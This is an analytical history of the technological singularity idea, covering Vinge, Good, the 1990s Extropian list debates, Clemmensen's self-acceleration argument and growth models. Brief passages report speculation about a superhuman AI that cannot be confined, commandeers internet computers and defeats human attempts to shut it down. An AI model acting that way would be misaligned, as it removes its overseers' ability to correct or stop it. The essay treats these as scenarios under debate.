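# Whether a Technological Singularity Needs Nanotechnology, and the Argument for Self-Accelerating Technology

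## What a technological singularity meant in the 1990s

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress becomes so fast, or comes from minds so far beyond ours, that earlier expectations fail. Some authors use the term for the speed, some for the minds, and some for the failure of prediction. The idea took shape in the 1990s among science-fiction writers, engineers and academics, many of whom argued about it on an internet mailing list. Many also expected molecular nanotechnology, in which machines build things by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Whether a singularity needed nanotechnology depended partly on which meaning of "singularity" one used.

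### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's paper

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, traced it to the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. In 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, in a tribute published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no mechanism or date. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and added that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

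The mechanism came from a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

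Vinge put the two together. He taught at San Diego State University and had been speaking about the subject since the 1980s, and he wrote his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. His central claim was that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways of getting there:

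- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between computer and user might become so close that one could fairably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Nanotechnology is not on the list. Vinge does mention Eric Drexler, the American engineer who proposed it, but he credits Drexler with showing how far technical improvement may go and disputes his view that people could safely confine a superhuman machine.

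Three of the four routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. A friend had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window has not yet closed. He acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, most participants thought computers with the raw power of a brain were ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could put the machines short by a factor of as much as ten billion.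 Vinge wrote that if the second minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would level off early in the 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required.

Vinge's choice of the word "singularity" was connected to his work as a science fiction writer. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wilder inventions millions of years ahead, but now their own extrapolations led soon to something they could not describe. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, people who have spent the crucial years in suspended animation come out to find the Earth empty, with no explanation. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes Hal Finney, a regular on the mailing list, who pointed out that the cause in the novel looks more like a technology that joined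 people into a group mind than like artificial intelligence.

### The Extropians and the exchange of 1998

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a loose group named after *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste, Presson and colleagues, 2011) describes them as people who favour technologies that seem a little weird to outsiders, such as cryonics, life extension, space development and artificial intelligence. Its list of ten basic books includes Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, along with works by Richard Dawkins and Ayn Rand. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) set out the wider outlook they shared, that the human condition is open to change, though most political thought treats it as a constant.

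Everyone on the list used the word "singularity", but by the summer of 1998 at least one member could not tell what it meant. In *The Singularity*, Moss (1998) asked whether anyone could explain it. He had heard it used for the date at which the population growth curve goes to infinity, for AI speeding up the creation of better computers, and for a superintelligence emerging from the internet. Otherwise, people seemed to use it for the point beyond which nobody can predict the future.

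Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to organize a more orderly discussion. In August, Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and that 13 had responded. Those invited, whom Hanson later listed in full in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, included Good, Drexler, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and Dan Clemmensen, who had published his own argument for self-accelerating technology in 1996. None of these five sent a comment, so the written comments include nothing from Drexler, who had proposed molecular nanotechnology. Those who responded included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, and several younger people who later became better known, among them Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and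 Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge answered all thirteen. Open debate on the list followed from 6 to 20 September.

### What the word could mean

*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight comments from fifteen years earlier, including one by Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics. He observed that authors had used "singularity" for at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that progress becomes so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds greater than human ones come into being. Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards, which is much stronger than saying that we happen not to know.

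Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress turned vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the outcome fairly well, it would be unclear whether Vinge had been wrong about the nature of the singularity or whether there had been no singularity at all. Bostrom granted that this question is purely verbal, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another. He thought it unfortunate that some had built Unpredictability into the definition. Anyone who really held that nothing can be known about the world after a singularity would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

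In *FAQ: superintelligence*, posted to the list that August, Bostrom (1998) defined "superintelligence" as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. It could be a computer program, a network of machines or a human brain with added circuitry, and it need not be conscious. He distinguished a weak form from a strong one, much as Vinge had done in 1993. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster, such as a brain copied into a computer and run at a thousand times its natural speed. Strong superintelligence is better in kind, in the way that a human mind differs from a dog's, and speeding up the dog's mind would not remove that difference.

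Broderick's comment also gave another division of the idea, into three versions, which he took from Sandberg, a Swedish researcher. In the first, the transcension, people change by augmentation or by moving into computers until they become something wholly different and unknowable. In the second, the inflexion point, progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment of steepest climb, after which growth continues but slows. The third is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which events become too strange for us to follow, though this may reflect only our own ignorance. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three because people used it to end discussions by saying that nothing about the world after the singularity could be predicted.

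The Extropians defined the Singularity as an inflexion point. Technology permits a larger population, which has more brains at work and so produces the next technology sooner. This growth must eventually slow as it nears physical limits such as the speed of light. Krieger and colleagues conclude that progress will be fastest at one time in history, which they call the singularity because it happens only once. They treat Vinge's version, a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, as a different and doubtful definition because the horizon moves with the observer. By 2030 people will presumably see further ahead than they did in 1993. That objection works against a singularity defined only by prediction, but it has little force if the event is the creation of a superhuman mind, which would happen at a particular time regardless of how far ahead people could see.

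In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had meant the word "singularity" partly to convey a prediction horizon, by analogy with physics and mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the name's greatest weakness was to suggest it. He called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence. The objections to unknowability seem to have surprised him a little. At his talks, people had usually objected that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas most of these commentators accepted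 that such a mind could be built and asked why they should be unable to understand what came next.

In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Vinge (1998) distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the change comes very suddenly, from a soft one, in which it comes gradually. He also allowed that there might be no singularity. If he had to bet, he wrote, he would rank a very hard takeoff arising from widely distributed computing as most likely. He ranked no singularity as next most likely, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

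In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. After reading Vinge's message, he gave in ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. That definition left out the speed of the changes, which Hanson most wanted to examine.

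Later attempts to clarify the term did not produce a single meaning either. Yudkowsky sorted believers into three schools, which the LessWrong Wiki lists as accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). In the version of his essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he wrote that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who dates future inventions by extending a smooth curve can hardly also hold that the future is unpredictable beyond a certain point. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the many definitions and models in circulation.

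### Why the definition matters for nanotechnology

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote in 1993, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was referring to a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent, who foresaw a comfortable golden age that would also be the end of progress. Cheap and spectacular goods would not amount to a singularity in this sense, however quickly they arrived. Vinge agreed when Bostrom suggested in his comment that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not be a singularity.

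If the singularity is instead defined by the rate of progress, nanotechnology alone could cause it. An assembler is a programmable molecular machine that could build other molecular machines, including copies of itself. Krieger and colleagues describe desktop factories based on assemblers that could make anything physically possible and copy themselves within hours. If such factories drove technical change to the fastest pace it will ever reach, that would be the singularity on the Extropians' definition, even if every engineer involved had an ordinary human brain. Some on the list expected nanotechnology to be the cause. Krieger and colleagues give about 2035 as the most common guess for when the singularity would begin, based on trends in computing, and mention that Drexler was reportedly predicting it much sooner. John Clark, another member of the list, argued in a post quoted by Hanson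 that AI was only one path to the singularity and nanotechnology another, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere".

Clark's remark is true of a singularity defined by speed. Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind, so nanotechnology matters only to the extent that it helps someone build one, most obviously by supplying far more powerful computers.

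## The argument that technology speeds up its own improvement

Good's argument about machines that design better machines is one case of the wider claim that technology as a whole speeds up its own improvement. Dan Clemmensen, a regular contributor to the Extropians' mailing list, gave the clearest general statement of this claim in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996). He later lost the paper, and it survives because Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to another list in January 2002.

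### Clemmensen's five premises

Clemmensen began from the observation that technical progress has been getting faster at least since the Renaissance. There are more people to contribute to it, and each can contribute more because the necessities of life take up less of their time. People also build tools that help them make further progress, and the rest of the argument rests on this. It has five premises:

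1. Tools help people make better tools.
2. Some inventions have raised the rate of progress itself. Clemmensen calls these thresholds and gives two examples, printing with movable type and the computer.
3. A coming invention will make it possible to produce the equivalent of further thresholds in very rapid succession.
4. Each gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement.
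5. Nothing stops the process early.

Clemmensen did not state one of these premises, that gains outweigh growing difficulty, but he needed it, since otherwise the thresholds would come further and further apart. He only briefly defended the claim that nothing will stop the process, when he considered what frightened people might do. He concluded that within a short time everything knowable would be known and anything physics allows would be achievable. This conclusion goes well beyond the premises, because very fast progress could still leave some questions that nobody can answer.

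He described the process as a curve. Between thresholds, progress grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. The curve gets steeper at each threshold, and at the last one it becomes "hyper-exponential", by which he seems to have meant that each doubling takes less time than the one before. He warned that this was an analogy and not even a loose mathematical model. The curve would have no singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would climb so fast that the difference would hardly matter.

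The warning was justified, because his mathematics contains a mistake. He wrote that each threshold increases the "mantissa", the number that multiplies a power, but this would raise the curve once without changing its growth rate. He needed a larger growth rate, which is in the exponent. An invention can make people richer by a fixed factor, make them grow richer at a faster but steady rate, or make the growth rate itself keep rising, and only the third produces runaway growth.

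In October 1997 Clemmensen explained to a puzzled member of the list that he used the word "singularity" out of deference to Vinge, and that the simplest equations for what he expected do not contain a singularity. He thought a better comparison was pure water, which can stay liquid below its freezing point until a slight disturbance makes it freeze at once. He thought the web already had, or would shortly have, enough hardware for a superhuman intelligence, and would become one once someone built the right software.

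This argument differs from the one about thresholds. Supercooled water freezes suddenly because it is already below its freezing point, but freezing releases heat. If the water starts ten degrees Celsius below its freezing point, only about an eighth of it turns to ice before the whole warms to that point. The rest freezes only as fast as heat escapes. Similarly, new software could bring a sudden jump by making better use of existing computers, but afterwards the pace would depend on how fast new computers appeared. Clemmensen's 1996 scenario follows this pattern. The new entity rewrites its own software within a few hours, until it is making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. To grow further, it has to order machine tools and more computers from manufacturers.

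### Three feedback loops

People in the debate often ran together three feedback loops, processes whose output raises their own later rate of output.

In the copying loop, machines build more machines like themselves. If one machine builds a copy of itself each day, and every copy does the same, there will be about a thousand machines after ten days and a million after twenty. The doubling time stays at one day because the millionth machine works no faster than the first.

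In the production loop, tools make goods cheaper, including other tools, which frees people and materials for further work. In September 1996 Clemmensen took this to an extreme. He argued that with molecular nanotechnology, making almost anything locally would cost less than shipping it from a central site, and that anyone with a design, some matter and some energy could leave the economy and live lavishly. Hanson replied that efficient physical production does not drive the economy, since firms also have to pay for retooling, inventing new products and marketing them. Clemmensen answered that assemblers would do the retooling by building tools to build tools. But that would not lower the cost of invention, and invention matters most for the rate of progress.

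In the design loop, people use tools to design new tools that can be better than the ones they started with. For example, engineers use one generation of computers to design the circuits of the next.

Clemmensen came to see that his argument needed the design loop even if assemblers worked. A week after the exchange about costs, he set out four propositions. He considered two of them proven in theory: that a molecular factory can build another such factory, and that people who have an assembler can build the first factory. He had read Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and found it convincing, apart from the thermodynamics, which he did not feel able to judge. He thought it unproven but likely that engineers know how to build the first assembler. Finally, he proposed that someone would write capable software for designing molecular machines. He called this a professional judgement and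 said that his discussions with Hanson had led him to state it. The factories would then multiply by copying themselves, and the software would design new things for them to make.

The five premises rely on these loops to different degrees. The premise that tools help people make better tools is true of the design loop by definition, and the other loops contribute by making tools cheaper and more plentiful. Printing sped up progress mainly through the production loop, because cheap books gave more people the knowledge they needed to invent things, while the computer did so mainly through the design loop. A rapid succession of thresholds also depends on the design loop, because copying and cheap production don't improve designs. The premise that gains outweigh growing difficulty is about design too, since the difficulty lies in finding the next improvement. The premise that nothing stops the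 process early requires all three loops to keep running, because a better design changes little until people build it in quantity.

### Whether feedback leads to a runaway

The argument starts from the fact that people use tools to make better tools. Kurzweil restated it in 2001 as a "law of accelerating returns" and extended it back to the beginning of evolution, with the more capable methods from each stage helping to create the next. Showing that this feedback exists does not establish a runaway, which requires the feedback to get stronger as technology improves. Every growing economy contains feedback of this kind. Farmers keep part of the harvest as seed, steelmakers build their mills out of steel, and firms reinvest their profits. Yet in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, each doubling takes about 23 years.

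Hanson pressed this point on Clemmensen in September 1996. He accepted that artificial intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, would improve their own hardware and software, and that the productivity of mental work would grow faster than ever before. But he wrote that the result would be "just a faster growth rate". He also doubted that progress in computing depends much on how clever the researchers are. If it did, he argued, firms would pay a higher premium for very intelligent researchers, and if it depended on the number of researchers, firms would hire many more. He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the expense lay in the dull work of trying them out.

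The argument from hiring is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on it.

A firm stops hiring researchers when one more would cost the firm more than they would earn for it. Because competitors get much of the benefit of faster progress, firms may hire too few researchers even when more would speed up progress considerably.

Clemmensen offers no measure of progress, so it is hard to tell whether printing raised the rate of progress or only added a great deal to what people knew. The computer is a more doubtful example. In the posts by Finney and colleagues from September 1998, Hanson pointed out that computers had become enormously faster with little increase in the rate of progress, as measured by economic growth. Finney suggested that there might be a threshold effect, with primitive simulation tools contributing little and the computers of the day still too weak to matter. If so,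 the computer had not yet raised the rate of progress, and Clemmensen should not have listed it as an invention that had. Even if both examples are sound, printing and the electronic computer are about five hundred years apart, which gives no reason to expect many such steps in quick succession.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that some coming invention will strengthen the feedback. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, told Clemmensen that he saw no sign of a "sudden change in feedback mechanisms". He expected the first assemblers to be hard to program, and he thought engineers would need a lot of trial and error to learn which designs are chemically stable. Clemmensen replied that the first computer didn't help build the second, but an assembler would help build its successor, so the trial and error would go much faster. This would be new in computing, but machinists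 have long used lathes to make parts for other lathes, and the growth that followed was ordinary.

Clemmensen made a stronger case with machines that help design themselves. He observed that "primitive precursors" already existed. A computer maker uses its own computers to develop the next model, and a firm that writes programming tools uses them to write better ones. He thought these had not led to runaway improvement because self-improvement was not their goal and their parts were too loosely integrated. Hanson answered that people had tried tightly integrated groups of this sort, with little success.

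The important difference is whether the designer improves along with the product. At a computer company, the engineers' brains stay the same from one model to the next. If a new model takes eighteen months to design, a faster computer shortens only the time the engineers spend waiting for the computer. If the computer does the designing, a machine twice as fast could halve the thinking time needed to design its successor, and each doubling could take less time than the last.

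Clemmensen reduced the case for such a loop to three assumptions. The first is that speed and knowledge are important components of intelligence, by which he meant the kind that people use in technical invention. The second is that computers, with new software and interfaces, can increase both in people who are already alive. The third is that a more intelligent researcher can come to understand intelligence better, and so increase it further. The first two assumptions are modest. The third is plausible too, but it leaves out how large the further increase will be. If a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total levels off at a little over 20 percent. If it leads instead to one of 11 percent, then 12.1 percent, and so on, the total grows without limit.

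Which of these happens depends on whether gains outweigh growing difficulty. Clemmensen expected a long series of "big wins", while Hanson thought that good changes are hard to find and usually small. Clemmensen's evidence was that computing capability had doubled about every eighteen months for thirty years. But engineers were designing with ever better computers throughout those years, and the doubling time did not get shorter. Clemmensen replied that all this happened before any intelligence had a computer as one of its parts. If so, the record doesn't show what such an intelligence would do, and it cannot count as evidence for a runaway.

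### Vinge's argument from the speed of thought

Vinge expected the feedback to get stronger, based on evolutionary history. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection tests a new trait only by letting real animals live or die with it. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and that they could create even more intelligent machines in even less time.

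Vinge improves on Clemmensen's talk of thresholds by identifying what changes, which is the time it takes to try something out. His argument also has a precedent, but only one. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, including brains. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. Something other than faster thinking must have caused that, and language, writing and larger populations are obvious candidates.

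Finney agreed that many things influence the rate of progress, but thought powerful computers could still increase it. Their simulations can be larger and more detailed than anything a person can hold in mind. His example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could examine billions of positions. Chess is a favourable case because its rules can be programmed exactly and a simulated game is as good as a real one. A simulation of a new drug or material helps only as far as somebody already knows the rules that govern its behaviour.

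Finney also suggested that if computers had problem-solving methods as good as ours, and their combined power grew to thousands and then billions of times that of all human brains, the ability to solve problems might plausibly grow by a similar factor. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate and came to dominate the economy, he reasoned, the economy might double every two years. That would be extraordinarily fast but still exponential, and he was not sure it was fast enough for what Vinge had described.

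### Whether anything could stop the process

Clemmensen expected that people who felt threatened would try to stop the process and would fail. Their least disruptive method would be to shut down all computers, or at least all networks. By then nearly all economic activity would depend on the networks, so a shutdown would cause havoc and probably unrest or war. A shutdown would also be unlikely to work once the new entity controlled more than a few computers.

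Vinge thought that people could not prevent the singularity even with years of warning. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected the work to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it. This strengthens his argument, because competitors could then create a superhuman mind without deciding to, just by continuing to choose the next useful improvement.

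The argument is weaker if people can recognize the decisive step when they reach it. Vinge believed that nobody could keep a superhuman machine as a tool, so the winner of the race would gain no lasting advantage. But a false belief in such an advantage might drive the race just as well. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states with military programs to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology and take very large risks in the final hours. He thought this could lead to human extinction.

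Competition explains why people would keep trying, but it does not ensure that they succeed. Vinge claimed that the singularity will happen if it can. In 1998 he described one reason it might not, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He also found it quite plausible that humanity would destroy itself before a singularity could happen.

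Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a more general objection in his 1998 comment, which Nielsen, a physicist then at Caltech, quoted in full on the list. Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. In the simplest equations, for example, a frictionless swing pushed in time with its natural rhythm swings wider and wider without limit. With any friction at all, the swings level off at a finite width, and half the friction allows swings twice as wide. Resistance therefore proves only that the result is finite, which Clemmensen and Vinge both accepted. To show that progress will level off early, Benford would have needed to show that the resistance is large.

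Benford used "resistance" to mean that nothing works perfectly. Glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind, and even those who got away would need everyone else to command physical power. Nielsen found this questionable without more evidence, because a superintelligence might get around the obstacles, or the interruptions might be temporary. But he thought Benford had usefully distinguished how long the change takes for an individual from how long it takes for a large group, since the two need separate arguments.

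Vinge replied that there may be problems nobody has guessed, and that some apparent barriers may be misconceptions. He disagreed with Benford only about dependence, because he expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure soon. Until then, they could grow no faster than power stations and factories run by ordinary people allowed.

### The charge that the belief is a religion

Other critics questioned why people found the argument attractive. In his 1998 comment, David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. Most earlier versions relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, but what he called techno-transcendentalism relies on knowledge and skill. His examples include Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that people with such hopes often have contempt for existing society. Yet Brin himself thought a singularity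 highly likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept. His own history of such hopes gives readers reason to be suspicious of that kind of reasoning.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, more harshly criticized a set of beliefs among his colleagues that he called "cybernetic totalism". These beliefs start with the idea that patterns of information are the best way to understand all of reality, including people, and lead to an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world as we know it, in which computers become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier compared this to Marxism, which also claimed to be the one complete path to understanding and taught that history has a fixed destination.

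Vinge had already answered this kind of charge in 1998. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any thinker who denies having such a bias is deceiving himself. When he read Yudkowsky's comment, which presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, he felt a strong wish to agree. He noted that many of the most persuasive ideologies have included the same two claims, whether or not they were true, but added that sometimes they are true. The appeal of a belief is a good reason to check its premises carefully and to give little weight to how many people hold it, but it cannot show that any of the premises is false.

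Clemmensen had made the same pair of claims, and concluded from them that people should bring the coming entity about as early as they can. If it is bad, delay is probably futile, and if it is good, everyone who dies in the meantime dies because of the delay. He thought it pointless to try to design a good one, because another group would get there first or the design would make no difference. This reasoning assumes that the entity is inevitable, which he had barely argued for. Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but he did not think effort was useless. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which people can start in one way or another, even if they cannot be sure which nudge is the right one.

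Lanier also had a technical objection, which he asked readers to judge separately. Hardware was improving exponentially, but he saw no sign that software was improving with it. Around 1990, indexing the files on his laptop took about an hour. In 2000, the same task had to run overnight on a far faster laptop, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. He also suspected that any layer of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. If so, a machine that rewrote its own software would make many small improvements quickly but large ones slowly. His evidence came from the software of the 1980s and 1990s, so the objection depends on the assumption that later software would develop in the same way.

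## When self-reinforcing growth runs away, and what history shows

Clemmensen and Hanson disagreed about whether each gain in technology would speed up the next one enough to start a runaway. A short equation shows how much is enough:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level of technology, measured by some number such as the calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys. The left side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per year. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback, so doubling A multiplies the yearly gain by 2^p.

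At p = 1, twice the technology brings twice the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. Below 1 the percentage rate falls as technology improves, and above 1 it rises. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the results are:

| p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
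|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 10, 14.1, 20, 28.3, 40 | about 750 years |
| 1 | the same | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5, 2.5 | about 33 years |

Clemmensen's premise that tools help people make better tools holds in all three rows. Even at p = 0.5, engineers add more each year as their tools improve, but the percentage growth rate falls.

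At p = 1.5, the doubling times of 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 years and so on add up to about 34 years. The first ten doublings take about 33 years and multiply technology about a thousandfold. The infinitely many doublings after that fit into roughly one more year. This is hyperbolic growth. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before the 34 years are up. But it might hold long enough to multiply technology a thousandfold, which would be enough for most people who used the word "singularity".

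The value of p depends on what one measures. Under Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", for example, hardware can have p = 1 while the effectiveness of software has p = 0.

### Yudkowsky's doubling series

The best-known argument for a runaway on the Extropians' list uses this equation without writing it down. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in a message to the list titled *Sites*. The essay's opening, which Papworth (2005) copied into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, and takes this to mean two years of work. Two years after machines as capable as people take over the work, their speed has doubled, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 +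 1/4 and so on adds up to 4, computing power goes to infinity four years after machines match human researchers. The opening gives 2021 as the year in which computers would match the raw processing power of the brain.

This is the case p = 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A, and the yearly gain is proportional to A². In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Michael Lorrey pointed out that the usual doubling time for computers was eighteen months, which would shorten the wait from four years to three.

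The twentieth doubling takes two minutes. Nobody could make and install new chips that quickly, so the later steps would need either better software alone or a vastly faster way of making hardware. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky accepted on Drexler's authority that fast hardware of this kind was possible. Eugene Leitl had disputed even the starting point in a 1996 exchange with Yudkowsky, because he thought ordinary computers were already close to saturation, with memory hardly getting faster. He expected machines with many processors to bring one more jump, after which progress would halt at the limits of printing circuits with light until nanotechnology arrived. But chip makers kept improving their products for decades without molecular nanotechnology.

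Hanson objected at once that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for the step from a doubling time of two years to one of two subjective years. In September 1998 he tested two readings of that step. If the doubling time depends on all thinking by people and machines, it should have fallen to a third since 1930, because the world's population had tripled, but it had not. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into computer research, it should have fallen as that field grew. Hanson had no figures for the field's growth, but he saw no such fall and did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

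Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the record so far. He doubted that engineers could have designed the latest chips without the earlier ones, and he saw no reason why the next step would make growth explosive.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to introduce positive feedback, not to make a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, since nothing guarantees that the doubling time in years of work will stay constant or that machines will have exactly human abilities. He still called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He has since moved away from the argument. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, and he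 rejected the answer that progress would drop to roughly its 1998 level. On his website, he now calls everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete.

### Adding the researchers

Hanson's objections are hard to settle with the simple equation because it does not separate the researchers from their tools. Economists who study growth use a longer version, best known from Charles Jones's work in the 1990s:

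dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

L is research effort. One can think of it as the number of researchers, human or machine, with a machine that works twice as fast counted as two researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how adding researchers affects progress. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if better tools and knowledge speed up research more than running out of easy ideas slows it down, and negative if the slowdown is larger. The constant δ (delta) sets the pace, as k did.

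If L stays fixed, φ takes the place of p, and tools alone can cause runaway growth only if φ is above 1. The history of chips is evidence against such a high value. If φ had been 1 or higher, the growing number of engineers would have shortened the doubling time.

If research effort L grows by a steady percentage each year and φ is below 1, technology settles into exponential growth at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which measures how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 0.5, a field that doubles its effort every ten years doubles its technology every twenty. If its effort stops growing, the growth rate of its technology declines.

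If φ is below 1, growth can run away only if better technology also supplies more researchers. Suppose the researchers are machines and doubling A also doubles L. L is then proportional to A, so the right side of the equation becomes a constant times A^(λ+φ). This makes p equal to λ + φ, and growth runs away if that sum is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same condition as r being above 1, because both mean that λ is larger than 1 − φ. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.2, r is about 0.6 and each doubling of A takes 23 percent longer than the one before. If φ is 0.8 instead, r is 2.5 and each doubling takes 19 percent less time.

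The value of r needed is higher if advances in technology add fewer researchers. For instance, if people still do part of the work and L grows only with the square root of A, r has to be above 2. Estimates of r vary widely between technologies, and the strength of the objection that improvements get harder to find depends largely on these estimates.

### World population and the year 2026

For most of human history, technology increased the number of researchers, because better farming and tools let more people live. If this feedback was strong enough, world population should have grown faster than exponentially.

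In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois reported runaway growth in the human population in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser because its members compete for food, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may make each person safer and more productive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

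The fitted curve is close to a simple rule in which the population equals 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent. The fitted value of p was 2.01, almost exactly the value in Yudkowsky's series, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years, and the choice of a Friday the thirteenth within that range was a joke. According to the paper, our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

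In early October 2026, five weeks before that date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The real number is a little over 8 billion.

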